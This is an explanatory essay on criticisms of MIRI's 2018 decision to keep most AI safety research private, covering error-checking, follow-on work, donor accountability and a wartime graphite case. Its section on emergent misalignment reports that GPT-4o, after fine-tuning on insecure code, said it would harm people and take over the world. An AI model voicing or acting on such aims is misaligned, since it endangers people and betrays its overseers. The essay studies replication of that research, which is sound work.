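# Criticisms of undisclosed AI safety research: error-checking, building on prior work, and accountability to donors

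## What undisclosed safety research is and why MIRI chose it

Most research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) is published openly. Researchers post papers to free online repositories, often before journal review, and others check the work and build on it. Undisclosed research is work whose results are shared only within an organisation or a chosen group. The best-known case in AI safety is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its new results private.

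MIRI does alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. The two overlap, because a better account of how a machine reasons could help one group control it and another build a more powerful one. Sharing safety results can therefore be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The main worry is that a safety result could also speed up capabilities research.

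Critics of undisclosed research have three main complaints. First, outsiders cannot check a hidden result for reproducibility (whether the same data, code or proof gives the same result) or replicability (whether a new study of the same question gives a consistent one). Second, outsiders cannot build on the result. Third, the organisation loses accountability to its donors because it cannot meet its duty to show them what their money produced. The strength of each complaint depends on what an organisation withholds and why.

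### MIRI and deconfusion research

MIRI's research has always been unusually abstract. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, a 2016 online question session, its staff said that most AI researchers ask how to build a practical system that achieves some outcome, while MIRI asks how to achieve the outcome given a capability that nobody has yet. Its 2014 agenda, "Agent Foundations", dealt with systems that must reason about themselves because they are part of the world they reason about.

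Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, describes the purpose of such work as "deconfusion", or making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians had no coherent answer to what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity". Georg Cantor and others later supplied the concepts, which an ordinary student can now learn. Deconfusion research on alignment looks for similar concepts, so that people could state the problem properly before anyone has a practical way to solve it.

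Soares admitted that, for now, people would have to judge progress in deconfusion research mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. The research has no equivalent of a spam filter's error rate, which a company can publish while keeping the filter itself secret.

### Five reasons for silence

An organisation that publishes nothing looks much the same from outside whatever its reason, and there are at least five.

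A research organization may withhold a result because it believes the result would do harm if it spread, a risk known as an information hazard. The case for withholding it depends on the content of the result, which outsiders cannot inspect.

An organization may withhold research to protect its competitive position. A company can keep a training method from its rivals even if no one thinks the method is dangerous. This kind of commercial secrecy hardly applies to a nonprofit with no product, but it is quite relevant to safety teams inside AI companies.

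An organization that withholds research may intend to publish it later. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to generate convincing misinformation. *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that the company first released a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and then larger ones in stages. In practice, delay and outright withholding are hard to tell apart. Partnership on AI's *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research* considers the possibility that other laboratories are making similar progress, in which case refusing to publish may only delay the availability of similar research by a few months or years.

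MIRI may also leave research undisclosed because it does not spend time writing it up. When asked in 2016 for MIRI's biggest mistake of the year, one staff member answered in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* that it had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals. Nearly a decade later, in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien wrote that MIRI offered no full list of its outputs and budgets because it wanted the freedom to try odd projects without justifying each one. He was replying to a reader who had attributed the omission to fear of information hazards. Sabien said that fear was why MIRI had closed its research by default, but not why it omitted the lists.

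An organization that discloses nothing may also have nothing to report. In the same discussion, Sabien gave his personal view that MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet and had produced "(essentially) nothing". A donor in 2021 could not have distinguished that outcome from a breakthrough too dangerous to mention. Economists call the wider problem adverse selection, in which an arrangement attracts those with the most to hide because nobody can observe quality. One possible remedy is private review, in which chosen outsiders read the undisclosed work and report only a verdict or a summary.

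These reasons can overlap. An organisation can be worried about a result while still polishing it and undecided about when to publish it. MIRI was in roughly that position in 2016.

### The logical induction delay

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical and logical statements and improves those probabilities as it computes for longer. Ordinary probability theory gives little help here because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, whereas people and machines have to guess the results of calculations they have not finished.

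The main idea is to treat probabilities as prices. Each day the algorithm posts a price between 0 and 1 for each statement, and a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. No gambler in a broad class who starts with finite wealth, sees each day's prices and bets whenever he likes should be able to win without limit. One of the test cases that led to this condition concerned the first digit of numbers too large to compute in the time available. In many such families of numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30 per cent of the time. If the algorithm kept pricing statements that the first digit is 1 at 0.5, a gambler could sell shares in one after another and win without limit. The prices must therefore settle near 0.3.

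Scott Garrabrant, then a MIRI researcher, writes in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he had the central idea on his walk to work in February 2016, and that he and his colleague Jessica Taylor showed the same day that a suitable market exists. MIRI (2016) released the logical induction paper on 12 September.

Garrabrant writes that the MIRI team put a lot of effort into making the theory clean for about six months, and that for much of that time it was also unsure whether to make the work public. This only partly supports the report that MIRI held the result for almost six months while it decided whether to release it. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, staff said the paper went through several rounds of drafting and review, with comments from people outside the team, and one staff member thought in hindsight that it should have been shorter and quicker. MIRI therefore did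 not hold a finished paper for half a year. Caution played some part in the delay, but it is impossible to say how many weeks it added.

The episode does show how little it took to concern MIRI. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result was not dangerous, even though it contained a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Soares observed that machine learning researchers were not using it. If a result so far from practical use needed that much care, most of what MIRI hoped to find next would need more.

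### The policy of November 2018

Soares announced the policy at Thanksgiving 2018, in a post that several MIRI staff members had helped to write. MIRI would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", which meant that results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because MIRI expected a specific safety benefit. Previously, anyone who wanted to withhold a result had to make the case for doing so.

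The policy allowed some disclosure. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes it as covering "our research overall", but Soares had written "most", and he outlined the new work while withholding its technical details. MIRI was building software to test its intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. It wanted new foundations for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent, as an alternative to gradient descent (repeated small corrections to a model's parameters), which developers use to train modern AI systems. Soares also mentioned in passing that he had solved the original version of an older problem on MIRI's public agenda. He wrote that the paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". The delay had little to do with the danger of publishing, since he said he was not putting much time into papers.

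Soares also wanted MIRI to have the option of sharing a finding only with selected groups, such as other closed safety teams, and of deciding later which findings were worth developing further.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* presented MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, and called the move the most extreme reaction yet to the question of how to discuss potentially dangerous work. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, was mildly favourable but did not endorse the policy. He told Axios it was useful that an AI research organisation had taken the step, if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. He was treating the policy as an experiment, which would produce data only if someone eventually reported the results. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter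 that safety and security concerns would reduce its own publishing in future.

### Soares's reasons

Soares wanted to explain how he saw the decision, and did not claim to have an argument that would persuade any rational person to adopt the same policy. His reasons are of quite different kinds.

The first reason is urgency. MIRI regarded artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, as a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and many of its staff were alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing. Explaining results took time away from finding them. Soares added that plenty of other people were already doing outreach, so MIRI could contribute more by working directly on the core problems.

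Soares also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to others. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Soares compared MIRI's current work to Faraday's journal, and thought that most scientists could reasonably skip the journal and wait for the equations. But by Soares's own account, Maxwell found the mathematics by reading Faraday. A journal that is useless to most scientists may be indispensable to one, and its author may not know in advance who that is.

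Soares also gave focus as a reason for nondisclosure, though he did not consider it a major one on its own. Early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people. He had noticed that people spend a lot of attention imagining what others will think of their research, and start-up founders who work in secret report something similar.

Another argument for withholding research is that it might advance AI capabilities. Suppose deconfusion yields a clear theory of how to build optimising systems that people can aim. That theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces single numbers with ranges that must contain the true answer. Interval arithmetic guards against hidden rounding errors but does not make computers faster, so MIRI could publish a theory like it widely without risk. Or the theory might resemble probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself,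 but which researchers drew on throughout the development of the machine learning systems that can. Soares thought both outcomes were plausible and believed that researchers could seldom tell in advance which kind of insight they had. He concluded that MIRI should hold results back, possibly for a very long time, until it could see where they led.

He conceded that this last argument is weaker if advanced AI is close, because new concepts would then have no time to influence capabilities. But working quickly matters most in that case. Staff at MIRI disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon. Because one reason is stronger if AI comes soon and the other if it comes later, the policy is hard to challenge by disputing forecasts.

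The final reason was that researchers would explore ideas more freely if they did not have to decide first whether those ideas were safe to publish. According to Soares, many of them avoided ideas whose consequences for capabilities they had not yet examined, which closed off a wide area that might contain most of the deep insights. MIRI had tried closed retreats and rooms, from which nothing could be shared without a laborious process, and researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. Under the new policy they could talk to colleagues first and worry about danger only when someone proposed to publish, so worries that turned out to be silly did not get in the way of the work. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impression. Soares did not compare what they produced in closed and open settings, so the benefit may be real but small. In a comment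 on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger 2018), David Manheim wrote that biosecurity has a parallel problem, and that having to keep what one thinks about separate from what one discusses is a real burden.

MIRI's reasons for withholding research differ in how long they apply. If ideas are too raw to be useful, the reason to withhold them ends once they become clear, whereas ideas that may advance AI capabilities become more dangerous as they get clearer. A reader of the 2018 post therefore could not tell whether success would lead MIRI to publish or to say even less.

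### The costs that MIRI conceded

The same post contains a list of ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, having fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- It would lose some of the benefit of speeding up researchers elsewhere by sharing insights as they arose.
- It would get less scientific feedback from visitors and outside scholars.
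- It would have a harder time raising money, because prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
- It would bear the social costs and the logistical overhead of keeping secrets.

Soares expected these drawbacks "to be substantial". MIRI would work to offset some of the damage to recruiting. He was "not presently very worried" about the loss to outside researchers, and he thought MIRI would probably bear the full effect of the other drawbacks. Elsewhere in the post, he also acknowledged that the policy would hamper collaboration with the few outsiders pursuing deconfusion themselves, and that late release would give others less time to build on a result and make them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

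MIRI accepted all this in 2018 because its circumstances had changed. Outreach had seemed more clearly its job before the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. That conference brought mainstream attention to AI risk, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Money had also become less scarce. Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was MIRI's main institutional funder from 2016 to 2021. Soares expected research to go significantly faster on balance.

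Later critics have thus mostly disputed the size of costs that MIRI had already named. Soares worried least about one of these costs because he thought few people were using MIRI's ideas anyway, but MIRI's staff had already acknowledged in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* that sharing early alignment ideas might draw other researchers towards safety work. In a comment on Bensinger's post, Ben Pace said the policy made sense for an organisation concerned only with its own research progress but was a very bad strategy for building a field. A commenter who was planning a dissertation on related problems said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights.

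Soares also wrote the list from MIRI's point of view. He described lost feedback as help that MIRI would go without, which is milder than the possibility that a mistake would survive because nobody else had seen it. He treated the donors' difficulty as a fundraising problem, whereas the problem for donors was that they couldn't tell what they were paying for. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer of AI safety organisations who had given to MIRI for years, declined to donate that winter for that reason.

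## Can errors be found in work that outsiders cannot see?

Without outside readers, mistakes can survive more easily in some kinds of results than in others, because checking a theorem is very different from checking an experiment on a language model.

### What there is to check

The work needed to reproduce a result from the same materials, or to replicate it in a new study, depends on whether the research is a proof, an argument, a program or an experiment. A careful reader can sometimes find an error without doing either.

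| Kind of work | Reproducing it | Replicating it | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Following every step to the theorem, by hand or with proof-checking software | Proving the same theorem by another route | A step that does not follow |
| Conceptual argument | Restating it and confirming that the conclusion follows from the premises | Arriving at the same concepts from an independent start | A word that changes its meaning halfway, or an unstated premise |
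| Code | Running the same program on the same inputs | Writing a new program from the description | A bug |
| Experiment on a language model | Running the same model with the same training data, prompts and scoring | Putting the same question to other models, or with other prompts | Unrepresentative test questions, or a result that appears in only one training run |

Reproducing a result can leave an error undetected, because a program with a bug may give the same wrong answer every time it runs. Someone has to read the code or write a second program from scratch to find the bug. Conceptual arguments are also hard to check because they contain nothing to run, so a reader who finds one unconvincing can't easily tell whether it is flawed or he has failed to understand it. Much of MIRI's deconfusion research consisted of such arguments, although the 2018 programme also included code, and logical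 induction came with proofs.

A research group can also avoid every error of this sort and still work on the wrong problem. A flawless theorem about idealised reasoners is little use if the machines people build don't resemble them. Larks's 2019 concern about talented, reclusive teams spending years on pointless work was about their choice of problem. Sabien later judged that MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but had essentially nothing to show for it, which likewise does not imply that anyone at MIRI had proved something false.

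Secrecy hides errors in results much better than it hides bad research directions. Nobody can find a faulty step in a proof without seeing the proof. But an outsider can dispute a direction from a general description, and Soares's 2018 post described MIRI's new work in outline. A sceptic could already object that nobody was likely to find a replacement for gradient descent in time, but couldn't get interim evidence of how the search was going.

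### The argument and its arithmetic

The case for outside checking rests on four premises:

1. Authors miss some of their own errors.
2. Outsiders catch some of the errors that authors miss.
3. Outsiders would in fact look at the work if they could.
4. Review inside the organisation is not a full substitute.

People outside a project sometimes notice errors that its authors miss. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that in 1939 he and Enrico Fermi thought they had shown that a nuclear chain reaction could run in a mixture of water and uranium, until a colleague, George Placzek, visited and showed them that they were wrong.

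Errors in undisclosed work might be harder to find because fewer people read it. If each of *n* readers independently finds a given flaw with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1, a closed team of three has a 27 per cent chance of finding the flaw, while a public audience of twenty has an 88 per cent chance.

This calculation assumes that readers find flaws independently, but researchers in a field read the same textbooks and make many of the same assumptions. Suppose that half of all flaws are invisible to everyone in the field, and that each reader has a 0.2 probability of finding any other flaw, so that the average reader is as good as before. Three readers now find a flaw 24 per cent of the time, close to the earlier figure, but twenty readers find it only 49 per cent of the time, and adding more readers cannot raise the figure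 above 50 per cent.

A paper may also have fewer close readers than downloads. Suppose that twenty people download a paper, each has a one in ten chance of reading it closely, and a close reader has a one in ten chance of finding the flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is then about 18 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent if three colleagues all read it closely.

Shared blind spots also affect closed teams, and probably more severely, because people who chose the same employer and talk every day are likely to share more assumptions than strangers do. If everyone on a team takes a false premise for granted, adding more internal readers won't expose it, but a single outsider who doubts the premise might. Outside readers may therefore be useful more because they think differently than because there are many of them.

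### Who read MIRI's work when it was open

Ben Pace thought in 2018 that MIRI's nondisclosure policy was bad for building a field, but in a 2019 reply to Larks he defended MIRI against the charge that it had escaped scrutiny. He didn't think MIRI's work had been checked substantially more when it was open, and he said most of academia and industry had taken no interest. MIRI had written many formal papers for the Puerto Rico conference in case a field suddenly formed around them, and as Pace remembered it, nobody really read them. He had supported MIRI because he found its general outlook sensible. He had never assumed that a wider community of experts was checking the details, because he didn't believe there were experts he could defer to.

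Pace named three people who had engaged with MIRI's work: Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI; Wei Dai, a computer scientist who wrote about decision theory; and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He was sorry that they could not engage with the new research. But Christiano and Dai had mostly been saying that they didn't see why MIRI's approach would succeed. Pace doubted they would ever have gone on to prove that it must fail, so he did not expect that staying open would have brought MIRI much more negative feedback.

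His list is somewhat too short, because some outsiders did examine MIRI's published work. Open Philanthropy had asked experts to assess MIRI's papers in 2016. Pace himself mentioned that a prestigious philosophy journal had accepted MIRI work on decision theory. In 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill published a critique of MIRI's theory, after MIRI's Abram Demski had responded to a draft.

In the simple model above, adding even three careful outsiders to three careful insiders raises the chance of finding a flaw from 27 to 47 per cent. Pace may also have undervalued the feedback he described. Two able people had studied MIRI's approach and could not see why it would succeed. That is about as clear a warning about direction as anyone is likely to get for abstract research at an early stage, though it does not refute the approach.

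Pace's reply undercuts the claim that MIRI shut out a large group of checkers in 2018, because no such group existed. It is weaker as a general defence of secrecy, because it describes the audience in one period, when the field was small. If nobody reads a published proof in 2015, someone can still read it ten years later.

### The German graphite measurement

A famous error in wartime physics survived while the correct result was kept secret. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without capturing many of them. The main candidates in 1940 were heavy water, which was very scarce, and carbon in the form of graphite. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University, found that carbon captured very few neutrons. Szilard wanted to keep the figure secret. Fermi objected angrily, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia,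 eventually sided with Szilard. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg mistakenly measured a much higher value. The German project gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never obtained in sufficient quantity.

The historian Spencer Weart wrote in his 1976 article *Scientists with a secret* that if Fermi had published his value for carbon, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". By his account, Bothe's colleagues missed an error that comparison with the American result would have exposed. Weart added that French and British physicists also overlooked carbon, so the secrecy kept the result from allies as well as enemies.

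*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) re-examines the German reports, which American investigators captured at the end of the war, and re-creates Bothe's experiment in a computer simulation. It corrects almost every part of the familiar story.

Bothe did not measure capture directly. He measured the diffusion length *L*, which reflects how far neutrons travel through graphite before a nucleus captures them, and worked out the capture cross section σₐ from the formula

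σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

A cross section expresses the probability of a nuclear event as an area, as if each nucleus were a target. *N* is the density of atoms, and σₛ is the scattering cross section, the target area for neutrons that bounce off. A diffusion length of about 36 centimetres gave 9.2 millibarns for the graphite as a whole. Bothe then burned some graphite to isolate its impurities, found that the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon. The theorist Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8 millibarns, and Bothe's margin of error was ±1 millibarn. Park and colleagues put the true figure for carbon at about 3.2 millibarns.

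Part of the error came from Bothe's scattering value of 4 barns; the modern figure is 4.93. Because σₛ is in the denominator, the low value made capture come out too high by roughly a fifth. The rest came from boron, which captures neutrons extremely well. Burning the graphite drove off some of the boron, so the ash appeared purer than the graphite was. Bothe had some reason not to suspect this, since another German laboratory had tested graphite for boron and found none.

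The Americans ran into both problems. Fermi relied on the same pre-war scattering measurement from Columbia, although physicists at Cambridge had measured 4.8 barns, which was much closer to the truth. In the same month as Bothe's experiment, Fermi also burned some graphite and was surprised to find less than half the capture he expected in the ash. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but a physicist at one of the graphite suppliers told him this was unlikely. Even Fermi's 1940 figure of 3.0 millibarns, which Pegram kept secret, was close to the modern value only because errors in his experiment happened to push it down. The American project got 4.9 millibarns when it repeated the measurement in 1942, and neither side ever calculated the right number.

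The incorrect scattering value had been publicly available since 1935, and physicists in two rival programmes used it. Bothe was the only one of them to correct it during the war, moving to 4.5 in 1944. Publication did not remove the shared blind spot described in the arithmetic above.

The boron error is better evidence for the critics, though on a fairly narrow point. In April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment, the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported about 7 parts per million of boron in the Siemens graphite that Bothe had used. But the German army circulated reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's finding and a scattering value of 4.5, Bothe could have arrived at 5.0 millibarns for carbon, practically the same as the American value. Secrecy from outsiders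 didn't prevent a physicist inside the programme from finding the error, but dividing staff into compartments apparently kept the correction from reaching Bothe, a problem that an organisation could avoid by letting all its staff read its results.

The correction probably would not have changed much. In its February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the boron but still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Park and colleagues think that was reasonable. German graphite contained more boron than any graphite Fermi considered, and Germany was desperately short of coke, which was the raw material for graphite and was also needed for steel. The Americans succeeded largely because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. So although Bothe's result contained a mistake, abandoning graphite was probably a sound choice of research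 direction.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a case study by Katja Grace, who concluded that Leo Szilard's efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation but may not have made much difference, since the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI warned that nobody had independently vetted her conclusions, but it published two of the interviews she had used so that readers could do some of the vetting themselves.

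The graphite case is an awkward comparison to use against MIRI. Szilard saw it as a benefit of secrecy that German mistakes would go uncorrected, whereas an alignment organisation has no interest in preserving its own mistakes.

### Re-running emergent misalignment

Pace's point about missing readers applies much less to current experimental work. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a finished model (training it further) on insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave answers saying that it was willing to harm people and wanted to take over the world, although the training examples contained only code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". Within about a year, other groups had looked for it using other models, training data and methods.

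*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) is one of the largest checks. It starts with a weakness that any reader of the original paper could find. Betley and colleagues based their headline rate of about 20 per cent misaligned answers on eight questions they picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. The effect was still there, but the choice of questions had made it look about three times as common.

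Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on twelve open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Any fine-tuning can do some damage, so they trained each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code to isolate the effect of the insecure examples. They did each training run with two random seeds, so that the two runs differed only by chance. They then wrote 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had each model complete every opening three times. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as showing emergent misalignment if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure version.

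GPT-4o showed the effect again, with misalignment on the new test 13.4 percentage points higher. The effect was much rarer among the twelve open models. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both seeds, and three more showed it with only one. It also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill the training was meant to teach. Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that emergent misalignment mostly results from training for too long, and that developers can usually prevent it.

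This substantially corrects the original picture, although it is not a strict reproduction for the open models. A test built on unfinished sentences may pick up different behaviour from one built on questions. The scoring is also imprecise, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and a second AI judge agreed only moderately on a sample of a hundred completions. Schreiber and Goldstein also made a few slips. They write that six open models never showed the effect, but their table lists seven. They advise developers that models above 200 billion parameters "showed consistent EM" (emergent misalignment), but one of their two models with 671 billion parameters showed it with only one seed. The miscount is trivial, but the overstatement about size could matter to a developer deciding which models need extra care. A reader can find both errors in a few minutes without running any code.

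*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks eight open models on how far fine-tuning shifts each of eight kinds of behaviour. Two of the models, Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, lost more than five percentage points of general capability during fine-tuning, so they may have scored worse partly because they had become less competent, which a single misalignment score can hide. But the study used only one seed for each combination of model and training data, so its error bars understate the uncertainty, as the paper states. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that this is a serious limitation. Llama-3.1-70B showed no significant effect with one of their seeds and a large, highly significant one with the other, so a study with one seed could have reported either result in good faith.

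None of these groups needed anyone's permission to disagree. The original finding was also attractive to check because it was alarming, the training set had only about 6,000 examples, and capable open models were free to download. A long, unfashionable proof in decision theory has none of these advantages, so although publishing it lets outsiders check it, few are likely to do so.

### What outsiders cannot repeat on a closed model

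Researchers could re-run the GPT-4o experiment without having the model itself because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. They sent in training examples and read the replies. If Schreiber and Goldstein had been able to test only open models, their two successes out of twelve would have looked like a failed replication, and they could not have told whether the original result was wrong or GPT-4o was unusual.

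The researchers could save copies of the open models during training and observe when the bad behaviour set in, but OpenAI's service did not let them do this with GPT-4o. They had to test GPT-4o less directly, by cutting the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction during training, to 3 per cent of its normal setting. The gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the coding task. This fits the explanation that emergent misalignment comes from overtraining, but it doesn't show when the misalignment appeared in GPT-4o.

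They also did not know how large GPT-4o is. One of their main findings is that bigger models are more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity across thirteen models. GPT-4o is one of the thirteen, and the calculation uses an outside estimate of its size, 200 billion parameters, which only OpenAI can check. If the estimate is badly wrong, the correlation will change.

Secret training data also limits what outsiders can check. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, and they suggest that insecure code weakens a model's earlier safety training. To test this properly on a commercial model, a researcher would need to know what safety training it had received and ideally repeat the fine-tuning on a version without it. Some methods for detecting or reversing the problem also require the weights, because they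 inspect or alter the model's internal calculations. Outsiders can try these methods on open models and hope that closed ones behave similarly.

Companies' internal evaluations are even harder to check. If a company reports a safety score but withholds the test questions, answers and scoring rules, outsiders can't reproduce the score or look for errors in the test. In the case of emergent misalignment, readers could discover that the choice of questions had inflated the headline rate because Betley and colleagues also published the lower figure. If they had published only the 20 per cent figure, without the questions, outsiders would have had no reason to suspect this. Companies do have a legitimate reason to keep some test questions private, since a model that has trained on them will score misleadingly well. For such tests, the practical alternative to publication is private review by outside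 evaluators.

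## Can others build on results that are withheld?

The second criticism of undisclosed research is that it prevents follow-on work, because other researchers cannot build on a result they never see, even if it is correct.

### What other researchers lose

Secrecy holds other researchers back only if the result would be useful to them, they would use it, and they would not soon have found it themselves. In that case, outsiders can lose in three ways.

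When a result is withheld, the most obvious loss is the follow-on work it would have led to. Researchers who would have built on it work on something else or start from earlier results. This loss is hard to measure because work that was never done leaves no record.

Withholding results can also duplicate effort, because a second team may spend months finding out what the first already knows. If both teams reach the same result independently, the repeated work has some value as replication, but only if somebody eventually compares the two.

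Outsiders also don't learn about negative results. If a team tries an approach, fails and tells nobody, other teams may try the same thing. Concerns about information hazards are usually weaker for negative results, because knowing that a method doesn't work seldom helps anyone build a more powerful AI system, although a precise account of why it failed may suggest what would succeed.

The first two losses trade off against each other, because the sooner outsiders rediscover a withheld result, the less time they go without it. Suppose an organisation withholds a result for *T* years, and outsiders rediscover such results at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that someone duplicates the work is 1 − e^(−λ*T*), and outsiders go without the result for (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ years on average. If *T* is 10 and λ is 0.2, the chance of duplication is 86 per cent and the average wait is 4.3 years.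 If λ is 0.02, the chance of duplication falls to 18 per cent and the wait rises to 9.1 years. A critic therefore can't claim both that a result was certain to be rediscovered soon and that withholding it was a great loss to the field. MIRI believed that few others were working on its problems, which makes long delays a more plausible worry than duplication.

### How useful early ideas are to others

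MIRI's main reply was that its early work was of little use to anyone else. Soares did not even expect machine learning researchers to use logical induction. It excited him because people could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier.

He also repeatedly found deep misunderstandings when he talked to people who had read MIRI's papers and tried to work out the motivation behind them. He concluded that they had not been getting much out of the papers anyway. He accepted part of the blame and apologised, saying that his papers for academic publication explained poorly what he had been confused about beforehand.

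Ben Pace, who recalled that hardly anyone read or built on MIRI's Puerto Rico papers, similarly thought he had wasted most of the time he spent trying to understand its research. It made sense to him only when Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski explained it in *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series of posts. He therefore didn't mind if MIRI went another three or four years without explaining its research, as long as a good explanation came at the end.

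This is decent evidence that publishing raw ideas can waste readers' time as well as writers'. But if the papers that readers misunderstood were badly explained, better explanations might have helped, as *Embedded Agency* helped Pace. The audience was also growing. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey of public work mostly from 2019, chose from roughly 500 articles and linked to more than 300.

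Some of that work was conceptual, and others built on it quickly. In 2018 researchers proposed two ways to penalise an AI system for having large side effects, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. By the end of 2019 a single framework covered both, and there was a new definition of impact as a change in people's ability to get what they want. A 2019 paper on mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own, also prompted further analysis and an argument about definitions. Garrabrant was one of its authors, so at least some conceptual work from MIRI staff had an audience by then. But two posts that argued forcefully that AI progress would be continuous received little reply, according to the review, even though many researchers disagreed with them.

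Critics can also draw an argument from Soares's own account of deconfusion. He thought that defining the alignment problem precisely was probably a serial task, in which people cannot clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. If so, withholding an early step delays every later step for everyone outside MIRI. This matters less if MIRI's researchers take the later steps themselves, but their programme ended with few results.

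His reply applies best to half-formed ideas that few people want, and much less to finished results or approaches that have already failed.

### A finished result and some failed approaches

The clearest example of a finished result is Soares's solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem. A tiling agent would approve a successor built on the same design, which could then approve another, like identical tiles laid across a floor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The first agent needs to be confident that whatever the successor proves is true.

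Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, makes it difficult for an agent to fully trust a successor that uses the same proof system. The theorem applies to formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove the sentence "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can already prove *P*. A system that could prove this sentence for every *P* could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. A simple agent that relies on a consistent system of this kind can fully trust only a successor with a weaker proof system, which can trust only one that is weaker still. The problem is to find a design that avoids this decline.

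Soares announced in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution while working mainly on MIRI's new research. Pace noted in late 2019 that it was still unpublished, and it does not seem to have appeared since. Pace believed Soares, but said he would be sad if MIRI didn't write up a few clear results, such as this one, over the following years.

After the announcement, anyone else interested in the problem knew that a solution existed, which may have been encouraging, but could not use it. They also had less reason to spend a year finding it when somebody else had already claimed it. No one can say how much this harmed the field, because the solution may have turned out to be unimportant. But if Soares delayed the paper only because he was putting little time into writing, the delay had no safety benefit to offset the harm.

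The loss is harder to see when the withheld information is about failed approaches. In the 2018 post, Soares acknowledged that many ways of looking for new foundations for optimisation were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed". MIRI evidently had views about which ones, and a list with reasons would have been useful to anybody tempted to try them, and probably not very dangerous. The same is true of the lines of research that MIRI later abandoned. Outsiders learned that the programme had failed, but not which ideas to avoid.

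Even under an open policy, some negative results would have gone unpublished, because researchers everywhere tend not to publish failures and journals prefer positive results. Soares complained that AI had no venue for modest reports that someone was now slightly less confused about a topic. MIRI's nondisclosure policy withheld from outsiders only the negative results that it would otherwise have written up, and there may not have been many.

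### How much follow-on work secrecy prevents

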